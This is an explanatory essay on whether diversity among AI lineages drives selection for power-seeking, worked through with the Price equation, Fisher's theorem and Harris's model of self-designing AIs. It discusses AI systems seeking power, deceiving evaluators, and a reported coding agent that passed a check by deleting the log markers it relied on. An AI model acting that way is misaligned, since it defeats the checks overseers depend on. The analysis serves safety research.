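# Diversity among AI lineages and selection for power-seeking

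## The argument that diversity among AI systems helps power-seeking spread

Diversity among AI systems is the degree to which the systems in use at one time differ in developer, training data, design or instructions. Many people who study AI risk regard it as a protection because it limits how many systems share a flaw. If every hospital and bank in a country ran copies of one model, for example, a flaw in that model would affect all of them at once. A competing argument, borrowed from evolutionary biology, treats diversity as a hazard because systems that differ may also spread at different rates. If the fastest to spread are power-seeking, meaning that they acquire more resources, influence or freedom from oversight than their tasks need, competition will fill the population with them.

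Both claims can be true. The argument that diversity protects concerns how many systems fail together at a given moment, while the evolutionary argument concerns how the population changes over many rounds of copying and replacement. A policy of diversity could reduce joint failures this year and still leave a more aggressive population in five years, so its value depends largely on the size of each effect and how quickly selection works.

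### The hedging benefit

Suppose that a newly trained model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw that testing does not catch. If an organisation runs everything on that model, there is a 10% chance that all its systems are flawed. If it runs two such models, and their flaws arise independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This drop in the risk of joint failure is the hedging benefit. But even without evolution, adding the second model raises the chance that at least one is flawed from 10% to 19%. Running two models therefore helps where a sound system can check, outvote or replace a flawed one, but hurts where a single flawed system can do all the damage on its own.

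*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure that a mixture of models should prevent. Agents built on the same base model make the same mistake on the same input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and designs. Counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is, as *Inferred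 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions.

Such figures would weaken the hedge. If two flaws each have probability p and a correlation of r, the chance of both is p² + r·p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, this gives 1% when r is zero and 5.5% when r is 0.5. At the correlations found in forecasting, it would be about 8%, barely better than the 10% for a single model. That probably overstates the risk, because good forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens, which is weak evidence of shared defects, and neither study measured dangerous flaws. But the 1% figure assumes that the flaws are uncorrelated, and real pairs of models will usually do worse.

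### Sampling and selection

A lineage is a line of AI systems connected by descent. The more independent lineages there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be aggressive, meaning that it will grab resources or escape its limits where others would hold back. If each new lineage has a 5% chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressive lineage among 20 independent ones is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

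This is a sampling effect. The expected share of aggressive lineages is 5% in both worlds, but variety replaces a small chance that every system is aggressive with a large chance that at least one is. For some harms, that is already a bad trade. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of research groups deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. The least cautious group determines the outcome for everyone, and adding groups makes a reckless one more likely. If all 20 lineages inherited their level of aggression from the same source, the chance of at least one being aggressive would fall from 64% towards 5%, but most of the hedging benefit would be lost too.

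Selection is a separate process, and it does move the average. Suppose there are 20 lineages of equal size, and the one aggressive lineage multiplies 10% faster than the rest in each generation, where a generation is one round of copying or replacement. The ratio of aggressive systems to others starts at 1 to 19 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Aggressive systems make up half the population after 31 generations and nine-tenths after 54. For prompts, which people can copy and revise in minutes, 54 generations might take an afternoon. For major model releases, they would take decades. If the aggressive lineage grew at the same rate as the others, it would stay at one in twenty, and if it grew more slowly, its share would shrink.

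The philosopher Millstein, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* cites, calls selection a discriminate sampling process, meaning that which individuals have successors depends on their traits. The draw that produced an aggressive lineage among the 20 was indiscriminate. Such a draw can harm a population without any selection, for instance when one bad system causes an accident and nobody copies it. Selection requires that the trait itself affect a system's fitness, which is how much the system contributes to the next generation, whether through copying, sales, imitation or allotted computing power.

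### What counts as descent

One AI system can descend from another in several ways, all looser than animal reproduction. A company can fine-tune a model, which means taking its weights (the numbers set by training) and training them further on the company's own data. An operator can copy an agent's prompt. A developer can train a new model on an older one's outputs, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) mentions that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, two model families from other companies, and that hobbyists and small developers have trained open models on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude. Rivals can also imitate a successful product's behaviour without using its weights or data.

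An AI system can have several parents, with weights from one, a prompt from another and training data from a third. It may therefore inherit only some of each parent's traits. A successor that takes only the weights loses any tendency to seek resources that came from the prompt, but a tendency in the weights may persist through any number of new prompts. Successors can also inherit weaknesses. In a small test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers on labels from one teacher. An attacker then needed fewer distinct attacks to break most of the group, although each classifier alone was about as easy to break as before.

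Whether selection acts on such a population is a question that the geneticist Richard Lewontin answered in general terms. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. One sales agent may operate under the rule "never break the law" and another under "don't get caught".
- **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. If the second agent closes more deals, more firms will license it.
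- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations. Next year's version, fine-tuned from this year's, keeps both the looser habits and the sales record.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not specify a mechanism of inheritance. Cultural transmission qualifies as well as genes do, so the conditions can apply to AI systems despite their irregular descent. Selection also does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs if one divides faster. Abundant computing power would likewise let slower-growing AI lineages keep growing, but their share of the total would still shrink.

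However, Lewontin's conditions do not determine which trait will spread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases, due to the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which a population has both fitness differences and inheritance but does not change. A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose that aggressive models sell best to customers who retrain them heavily, while aggressive models whose successors stay unaltered sell poorly. Aggression is then correlated with high sales, and successors resemble their parents on average, but the population need not become more aggressive because retraining has removed the trait from the popular copies. The Price equation has separate terms for selection and imperfect inheritance.

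### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI at length. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, can be set out as follows:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers and the agents themselves will copy, modify and imitate what came before.
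3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others. Together with the first two premises, this means that natural selection acts on AI systems.
4. Competition between companies and between states will push them to adopt the most effective agents and to cut back oversight, so that selection may outweigh the intentions of safety-minded developers.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation at the expense of others, with or without any such intent. The forces that temper selfishness among animals and people, such as kinship and reciprocity, will do little to protect humans from more capable AI systems.
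6. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and power-seeking is one of the forms their selfishness will take.

Premises 1 to 3 are easy to accept. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as a descendant if its makers reuse an architecture or dataset that worked, and heredity is almost guaranteed under such a broad definition. In his lecture slides of the same title, he concludes that the danger is a matter of degree, since some selection is bound to occur. The argument depends more on premises 4 and 5. Critics of premise 4 reply that developers choose which systems to copy, much as breeders do.

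Hendrycks links selection to power-seeking through side-constraints, which are rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. In an illustrative story, companies give their agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with rules such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule generally do better because they can break the law when doing so would help and go unnoticed, though they may do so only rarely. Other companies then copy the more successful design or lose business to it.

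The argument relies on the mathematical fact that the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any smaller set within it, as long as the value of each option stays fixed. That condition may not hold. If customers avoid an agent because it is willing to cheat, or insurers charge more to cover it, having the extra options lowers the value of all the others. A constrained lineage, which forgoes some profitable or power-increasing actions, may then do better.

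In the section on variation, Hendrycks recommends variation among AIs in terms drawn from farming and finance, because it limits cascading errors and "increases robustness by decorrelating risks". In the same section, Hendrycks describes variation as a necessary condition for natural selection, and in the conclusion he adds that evolutionary pressure will be high if there are many varied AIs. He also cites Fisher's theorem, which ties the rate of adaptation to the amount of variation. These claims are consistent, but the robustness Hendrycks describes belongs to the AI population, which becomes more resilient and so propagates itself more. People benefit from that robustness only while the surviving systems still work for them.

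The worry is older than language models. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and predicted that machines improved this way would become supreme. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave the modern version of the argument, that in a future population of copied minds, variants that put reproduction above everything else would prevail even if they started as a small minority. Bostrom thought this could be avoided by preventing such variants from arising or by changing what counts as fit, but that only a single worldwide decision-making power could make the second solution last.

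### The premise that power-seeking raises fitness

This argument assumes that systems that seek power leave more successors than systems that don't, which Lewontin's conditions do not imply. If power-seeking systems leave fewer successors, the same variety and competition will make the population less power-seeking, and more variety will speed up that change.

Hendrycks gives two reasons for the assumption. An agent with more influence and resources is better at its owner's tasks, so the owner keeps it and others adopt it. A system that has made itself part of daily operations is also hard to switch off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a drive for domination is typical of organisms that had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems the opposite of selfish. This reply has force, but it doesn't address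 whom the systems are useful to. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may be very useful to its owner. Butler also thought that selection favored usefulness, and he expected it to end in human subjection.

Two formal models suggest that whether diversity helps power-seeking spread depends on what the environment rewards. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine a lineage whose copies all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that chose the task leave successors, and in the other 20%, only those that followed the rule do. A lineage that always picks the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20, even though each copy is rewarded only 68% of the time, against 80% for one that always picks the task. If the environment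 rewards only task completion, the lineage that always picks the task wins. The sudden extinction occurs because the model assumes that unrewarded copies leave no successors. Where breaking the rule brings only a modest fine, always picking the task would be safer.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test the premise more directly. Their self-directed systems devote all their resources to replicating themselves, while aligned ones use some of theirs to serve people. The aligned systems lose out if the benefits they produce, such as a richer economy, reach all lineages equally. But copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure and can fail together, and people may then choose to restore the systems that have helped them. Under those conditions, selection can favour a lineage that mixes aligned and self-directed behaviour over one that is wholly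 self-directed. The advantage disappears if people are poor at telling helpful systems from the rest, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves.

These results describe hypothetical worlds, so they show only that the premise can fail. Evidence on whether it holds in practice could come from settings where lineages already compete and people can count the survivors, such as experimental markets of language-model agents, downloadable models, and chatbot personas. Mortgage lenders in the years before 2008 provide a human precedent.

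## How the Price equation and Fisher's theorem apply to AI lineages

The Price equation splits the change in the average of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to successors differing from their parents. George Price first derived it for gene frequencies, but in *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) he also applied it to students. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start the course and those who complete it. An additional term accounts for any change in students' IQs caused by the course itself. For AI lineages, a power-seeking score replaces IQ, and fitness replaces the chance of passing.

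### Deriving the equation

The derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) needs three quantities for each lineage: its share of the population (q), its fitness (w, here the number of successors per system), and its power-seeking score (z). A bar over a letter marks the population average, and a prime marks the next generation.

1. Each lineage's share grows or shrinks according to its fitness relative to the average, so q′ = q·w/w̄.
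2. The next generation's mean score is the sum of q′·z′ over all lineages, where z′ is the average score of a lineage's successors.
3. Write z′ as z + Δz and subtract the old mean. The change in the mean is the sum of (q′ − q)·z plus the sum of q′·Δz.
4. Replace q′ with q·w/w̄ in both sums. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and score, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when lineages with above-average scores tend to have above-average fitness. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term, the change that comes from some lineages growing more common than others. E(w·Δz)/w̄ is the transmission term, the average difference in score between successors and their parents, with more weight given to parents that have more successors.

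For systems with several parents, Frank's definitions credit a fraction of each descendant to each ancestor. The analyst has to choose the fractions, and the choice can shift change between the selection and transmission terms without altering the total change in the population. For example, a system might score 0.8 and have weights from a lineage that scores 0.1 and a prompt from a lineage that scores 0.9. An analyst who credits the system entirely to the lineage that supplied the weights will record an increase of 0.7 in transmission. Crediting it entirely to the lineage that supplied the prompt instead gives a decrease of 0.1 in transmission and one more descendant for the higher-scoring lineage, which counts toward selection.

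### Three lineages over one generation

Suppose that three lineages make up a population, with these invented values:

| Lineage | Share | Power-seeking score | Fitness | Share one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.556 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.306 |
| Aggressive | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.139 |

Mean power-seeking is 0.24 and mean fitness is 1.08. The average of fitness times score is 0.294, so the covariance is 0.294 − 0.24 × 1.08, or 0.0348. Dividing by 1.08 gives a selection term of 0.032. If every successor has exactly its parent's score, the transmission term is zero and mean power-seeking rises from 0.24 to 0.272, even though no individual system has become more power-seeking. The aggressive lineage is only a tenth of the population but contributes about 80% of the covariance, so a rule that removed it would remove most of the selection.

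If all three lineages have the same fitness, the covariance is zero and the mean stays at 0.24, even though the population is exactly as diverse as before. If the constrained and aggressive lineages swap fitness values, so that the constrained one has 1.5 and the aggressive one 1.0, the covariance becomes negative and the mean falls to 0.210.

If fitness values return to their original levels and developers retrain every successor to lower its score by 0.05 without affecting its fitness, the selection term is still 0.032, but the transmission term is −0.05, so the mean falls to 0.222. Developers could also offset selection by retraining only the aggressive lineage's successors. Lowering their score from 0.9 to about 0.67 would cancel the effect of selection, because that lineage leaves the most successors per system.

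A fixed correction may offset selection for only a few generations. As the aggressive lineage grows, the selection term increases from 0.032 to 0.040, 0.049 and then 0.057. In the fourth generation it exceeds the correction of 0.05, and average power-seeking starts to increase. If scores cannot go below zero, the increase starts a generation earlier, because the constrained lineage has no power-seeking left to remove.

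### Fisher's theorem and the meaning of "variation"

The trait in the Price equation can be anything measurable, including fitness itself. Putting w in place of z turns the covariance of fitness and score into the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. If successors also inherit their parents' fitness unchanged, the transmission term disappears, leaving

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the variance in fitness is 0.0216. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.08 gives 0.02, so mean fitness rises to 1.10. A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions mean fitness never falls. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the same result for populations without mutation, but warns that AI systems that design their own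 successors would be very far from meeting that condition.

Fisher's theorem concerns variance in fitness. In the version that Hendrycks cites, adaptation is "directly proportional to the variation", but "variation" is too broad a word for an argument about whether diversity is dangerous. A thousand lineages with different architectures, training data and personalities have no variance in fitness if they all spread at the same rate. There is variance in fitness even between two nearly identical lineages if one spreads faster.

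The variance also has to be heritable. *The Price Equation Program* splits variance in fitness into a part due to inherited factors and a part due to circumstances that successors do not inherit. Only the first part carries over to the next generation, and ignoring this distinction can cause a very large error. Suppose that in each of the three lineages, luck decides which half of the systems get copied. The unlucky half leave no successors, and the lucky half leave twice their lineage's average. The variance in fitness among individual systems is then 1.21, and someone who carelessly applied the theorem to it would predict that mean fitness more than doubles in one generation, to 2.20. Mean fitness still rises only to 1.10, because the successors of lucky systems are no luckier than the rest.

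The theorem also implies nothing about power-seeking. When the constrained and aggressive lineages swapped fitness values, mean fitness rose from 1.33 to 1.36 while power-seeking fell. Linking fitness to power-seeking requires another form of the selection term, which *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) uses to restate Darwin's argument. In this form, the covariance equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the example the slope is 0.62, so 0.1 more power-seeking goes with about 0.06 more fitness. If the lineages' power-seeking scores were half as far from the mean and the slope stayed the same, the variance would be a quarter as large and the selection term would fall from 0.032 to 0.008.

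Diversity therefore contributes to selection for power-seeking only when it includes heritable differences in power-seeking and the slope is positive. An organisation could in principle get the hedging benefit without the selection by using models with unrelated flaws and equally low power-seeking scores. But the benefit may be hard to separate from the selection, because developers who train their models differently will probably also differ in how tightly they constrain them.

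### Price's reading of the theorem

Fisher thought that the theorem held "the supreme position among the biological sciences" and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Other geneticists could not reproduce the result as generally as Fisher had claimed it, and many concluded that it held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread it as describing the total change in mean fitness, when Fisher meant only the part that natural selection causes directly. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including climate, crowding, other species and even interactions between genes. The AI equivalent of an interaction between genes would be a prompt that helps a system spread only in combination with certain weights.

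Read this way, the theorem is true but implies much less. Selection always improves a population's fit to the conditions of a moment ago, but those conditions keep changing, partly because the population has changed. Price concluded that mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise, and that the theorem was less important than Fisher had believed. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen defends the partial change as a simple and sound idea that Fisher explained badly.

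Suppose customers grow wary as the aggressive lineage spreads, and its fitness drops from 1.5 to 1.25. Selection still adds 0.02 to mean fitness, but the change in customers' behaviour subtracts 0.035, so mean fitness falls to 1.065.

Price also pointed out that average growth has to stay near zero in the long run, or a species would either die out or overrun the earth. Computing power might limit AI systems in a similar way. If there are only enough chips to run a fixed number of systems, each system leaves one successor on average, and mean fitness stays at 1. Dividing each lineage's fitness by 1.08 fits the example to that limit. The shares then change as before, and mean power-seeking still rises from 0.24 to 0.272. A population can become steadily more power-seeking without its mean fitness increasing, so a lack of overall growth would not be reassuring.

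### Why the equation predicts nothing by itself

The derivation used only definitions and algebra, so the Price equation holds for any population, provided that someone can identify each successor's parents. Critics consider this a weakness. As Frank recounts, the mathematician Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner replies that this advice is very useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection, and forecasts require models with more assumptions.

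Both sides accept that the Price equation is an identity. It is equally consistent with power-seeking spreading and dying out, so an argument that power-seeking will spread also needs evidence that the equation's covariance term is positive and that retraining does not outweigh it. Hendrycks cites the equation in support of Lewontin's conditions but does not supply that evidence by doing so.

Measuring the covariance requires two counts of the population, a record of descent, and a score for each lineage. In the example, someone who saw the aggressive lineage go from 10% to 13.9% of all systems could divide the second figure by the first to get a relative fitness of 1.39. But that wouldn't show why the lineage grew. It may have grown by chance, which matters a great deal when there are only three lineages. Gardner's remedy is to use expected fitness, averaged over all possible outcomes, but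 an observer sees only one of them. A comparison population without selection helps to isolate the transmission term, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one for that purpose.

The aggressive lineage might also have grown because it was cheap, not because it sought power. The selection term would still be 0.032, because a covariance measures association regardless of cause. But the cause matters for intervention, since developers who remove power-seeking will lose business if that trait is what attracts customers. If customers come for the low price instead, a developer could offer an equally cheap system without the power-seeking, and the covariance would shrink.

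### How selection uses up variance

The Price equation describes one generation at a time. Projecting it further requires assumptions about what happens to fitness later on. The simplest is that each lineage keeps the same fitness and the same score indefinitely, which gives these results for the example:

| Generation | Share of aggressive lineage | Mean power-seeking | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness |
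|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.240 | 1.080 | 0.0216 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.272 | 1.100 | 0.0278 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.548 | 1.274 | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.767 | 1.414 | 0.0311 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.895 | 1.497 | 0.0014 |

The variance more than doubles at first, because the fittest lineage starts out rare and variance peaks when that lineage makes up about half the population. After that, selection reduces the variance that drives it. By generation 20 almost none is left, and the population is close to a monoculture of its most aggressive members, with most of the hedging benefit gone. Unless new variants arrive, mean power-seeking cannot exceed 0.9, the score of the most extreme lineage at the start.

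New variants would very likely keep arriving in AI lineages, since developers produce new models and prompts all the time. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, compares biological populations with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that tries random variations on a current best solution, moves towards the ones that score well, and repeats. In a biological population, strong selection reduces variation, which slows further change until mutation restores the variation. CMA-ES is designed to maintain enough variation to avoid this slowdown. A company that used an automated search to improve its agents might do the same, so running out of variation is a poor safeguard wherever people or programs keep supplying new variants.

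### Selection inside training

Frank shows that many learning algorithms, including CMA-ES, share the form of the Price equation. The selection term is a slope multiplied by a variance. If a population of possible parameter settings for a model shrinks to a single setting, the slope becomes the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the parameters improve performance most. In gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, a fixed step size replaces the variance. Adam, a popular refinement, adjusts the step for each parameter and adds momentum from earlier steps. Frank places this momentum in a separate "bias" term derived from the transmission term. Bayesian updating also fits, with the probability of a hypothesis as its share of the population and the likelihood of the data as its fitness.

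Frank presents this as a common mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce selfish systems just because natural selection produced selfish animals. It does mean that people can use the Price equation to track a trait during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The population consists of pairs of prompts and answers, and the fitness of a pair is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for any trait readable from the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

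Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user about the right answer. Training rewarded only correct answers, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The reward did not favour agreeing with the user, but agreement had correlated with correctness, so it spread. The researchers estimated the selection term at each step, and it closely matched the change they measured directly. In a simpler simulation, a trait that correlated negatively with reward declined, and a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

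The experiment used a very small model and an easily measured trait, and it did not involve power-seeking. But it is relevant to the transmission term for whole lineages, because selection among answers during retraining is part of what makes a successor differ from its parent. Frank's 2012 article describes how to account for this kind of selection by nesting a second Price equation inside the transmission term of the first. The example with three lineages assumed that retraining lowers every score by 0.05. If the answers that earned the most reward also happened to be slightly more power-seeking, retraining might raise every score by 0.05 instead. Mean power-seeking would then rise from 0.24 to 0.322 in one generation, with 0.05 of the increase coming from the developers' retraining and 0.032 from competition between lineages.

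## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

In the three-lineage example, retraining changed each successor's power-seeking score by a small, fixed amount. An AI system that designs its successor could change the score by any amount, because the successor need not resemble its designer. Harris models evolution under those conditions and works out which lineages win in the long run.

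### From mutation to a tree of designs

Standard models of biological evolution treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible. Since a later mutation can undo an earlier one, a population under steady selection settles into a stable mix of types. A very fit type whose mutants mostly fail can lose to a less fit type whose mutants do almost as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments on viruses have confirmed it.

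Harris replaces reversible mutation with a one-way tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A line of programs practically never returns to an earlier design because there are so many possible programs. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

The probability that a program proposes a given successor depends on the program's code, and people cannot set that probability. They control fitness, which in this model is the computing power they allocate to each program's descendants. They might base the allocation on automated test scores or on their own judgement, but they can choose only among the designs that programs propose.

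The tree starts from a single program. If there are several starting programs, Harris treats them as branches of an imaginary common ancestor. Variation comes from the design process itself, so even a world restricted to one AI lineage at the start could end up with many.

### Long-run growth and takeover

Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree is a single path. Fitness can then change in any way along the path, and might even halve in every generation. The newest program would still make up the whole population because it has no rivals. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and all the change comes from the transmission term. A company that always ran whatever successor its current model proposed would be in this position and would have no guarantee of improvement.

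When the tree branches, lineages compete, and Harris compares them by their lineage exponent, which is long-run growth per generation. Harris starts with one unit of a program, multiplies by the average fitness of its living descendants in each generation, and takes the s-th root of the result after s generations. The exponent is the value that this root approaches as s increases. For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2, although the ordinary average of its fitness is 2.5. If a lineage fluctuates so much that the root never converges, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

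According to the takeover criterion, which does not include present fitness, a lineage's share of the population approaches 100% if its exponent is higher than that of everything else combined. Suppose that lineage A has a fitness of 1.2 in every generation. Lineage B has a fitness of 0.9 for the first ten generations, while its programs work out better ways to design successors, and 1.4 after that. If the two lineages start at equal size, B makes up 5% of the population after ten generations, overtakes A in generation 29, and reaches 96% by generation 50.

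Anyone who measured the covariance between fitness and a trait during the first ten generations would have concluded that selection favoured A's traits. Such early measurements could hide the eventual success of either a power-seeking lineage or a constrained lineage whose programs were better designers. The model also lets a lineage shrink indefinitely without disappearing. A company that dropped any lineage with less than a tenth of the company's computing power would have dropped B in the eighth generation.

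A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total includes everything the descendant produces. In one of Harris's examples, every program designs one better and one worse successor, and the steps halve in size each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, and a line that always takes the better step approaches 2. A line whose first step is worse can never get above 1, even if every later step is better. Lineages that have taken a worse step may still produce many descendants for a while, but their share eventually falls to zero.

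Harris's growth formula describes lineages and does not generally apply to traits such as power-seeking. A constrained program might design a power-seeking successor, so constrained programs, as well as power-seeking ones, can add to the number of power-seeking programs. Eliminating every existing power-seeking lineage would therefore not prevent the trait from appearing again.

### When fitness does rise

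Fitness rises to the highest reachable level if every AI has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, meaning one that only ever produces more copies with the same fitness. Harris calls this condition η-locking. If copies could design less fit AIs, average fitness might fluctuate forever.

The result also requires fitness to have an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of each unlocked program's successors are locked copies, so the unlocked population cannot grow by more than a factor of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, per generation. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.8 outgrow it, and the fittest of them outgrow the rest. Almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies with fitness close to 2. If fitness has no upper limit, very unfit programs can repeatedly make up a large fraction of the population.

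A developer who keeps every old model running alongside its successors comes close to meeting the locking condition, while one who retires old models does not. Locking is a strong form of heredity that preserves whatever raises fitness, whether or not people want it preserved.

### Deception and catastrophe

Harris applies the result to programs that can deceive the people evaluating them. Each program has a capability level and a deception strategy, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Suppose capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5. Under locking, fitness converges to 2, which requires both contributions to approach their maximums. Selection therefore produces programs that are both highly capable and highly deceptive.

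This conclusion depends on the assumption that capability and deception evolve independently and do not limit each other. If deception took effort away from useful work, the population would settle on the mix of the two with the highest total, which might include little deception. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut their computing power, honesty would be the fittest strategy and the same theorem would predict honest programs.

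A program can have high fitness without having high utility, which is how much good it does for people. If expected utility varies smoothly with fitness and potential losses are limited, the population's average utility converges to the expected utility at maximum fitness, which could be good or bad. If losses have no limit, average utility may not converge. Harris gives the example of utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. Nearly all programs might be close to maximum fitness, but a single program with zero fitness would outweigh all the good they do, even if it ran only once and never spread.

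### Objective criteria and the model's omissions

Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Selection would then no longer favour programs that deceive human evaluators. Programs might still exploit flaws in the test, which researchers call reward hacking.

In practice, reward hacking can look much like deception. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked for hallucinated tool use, where an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. A descendant earned a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test relied on. No human judge was involved, but the agent disabled a check that people depended on.

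Objective criteria also do little to prevent power-seeking. If programs score higher when they have more resources, a test that measures only results will reward programs for acquiring resources, where a human evaluator might have noticed the behavior and objected.

The AI programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions, or change how they design successors when a competitor becomes more common or people start behaving differently. A program's fitness does not depend on which others are running, so the model cannot represent customers who grow wary as aggressive systems spread. Lineages also cannot merge or borrow code, although real ones can. With borrowing, a losing lineage could survive by copying the winner's methods, and a trait could take over even if the lineage in which it first appeared died out.

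### Selection, learning and search

Harris's theorems concern where evolution ends up, while Lo and Zhao calculate how fast it gets there. As in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model of tasks and rules, the fastest-growing lineage divides its members between two actions in proportion to how often each is rewarded. Conditions then change, so that the best division moves from 40:60 to 60:40. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that divides itself 60:40. Lo and Zhao measure how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses by being badly adapted, under three mechanisms:

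- **Darwinian evolution.** Behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. This takes about 145 generations.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** Members of the common lineage also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass on what they learned. This takes about 22 generations.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the common lineage also generates variants of itself, and an outside evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. With one variant per generation, this takes 6.2 generations.

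The Darwinian process is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out so rare. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. But the Lamarckian process can be even slower. It takes 223 generations if learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation.

In agent-directed evolution, the agent also chooses how many variants to generate. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, so an agent that maximised speed would generate as many as its resources allowed. An agent that minimised cost would stop earlier, because each new variant costs the same but speeds up adaptation less than the one before. The table shows this for variants that each cost 5% as much as a generation of learning. Its last column uses Lo and Zhao's formula, which divides the cost of a generation by the rate of adaptation.

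| Variants per generation | Generations needed | Long-run cost (learning alone = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 100 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 27 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 22 |

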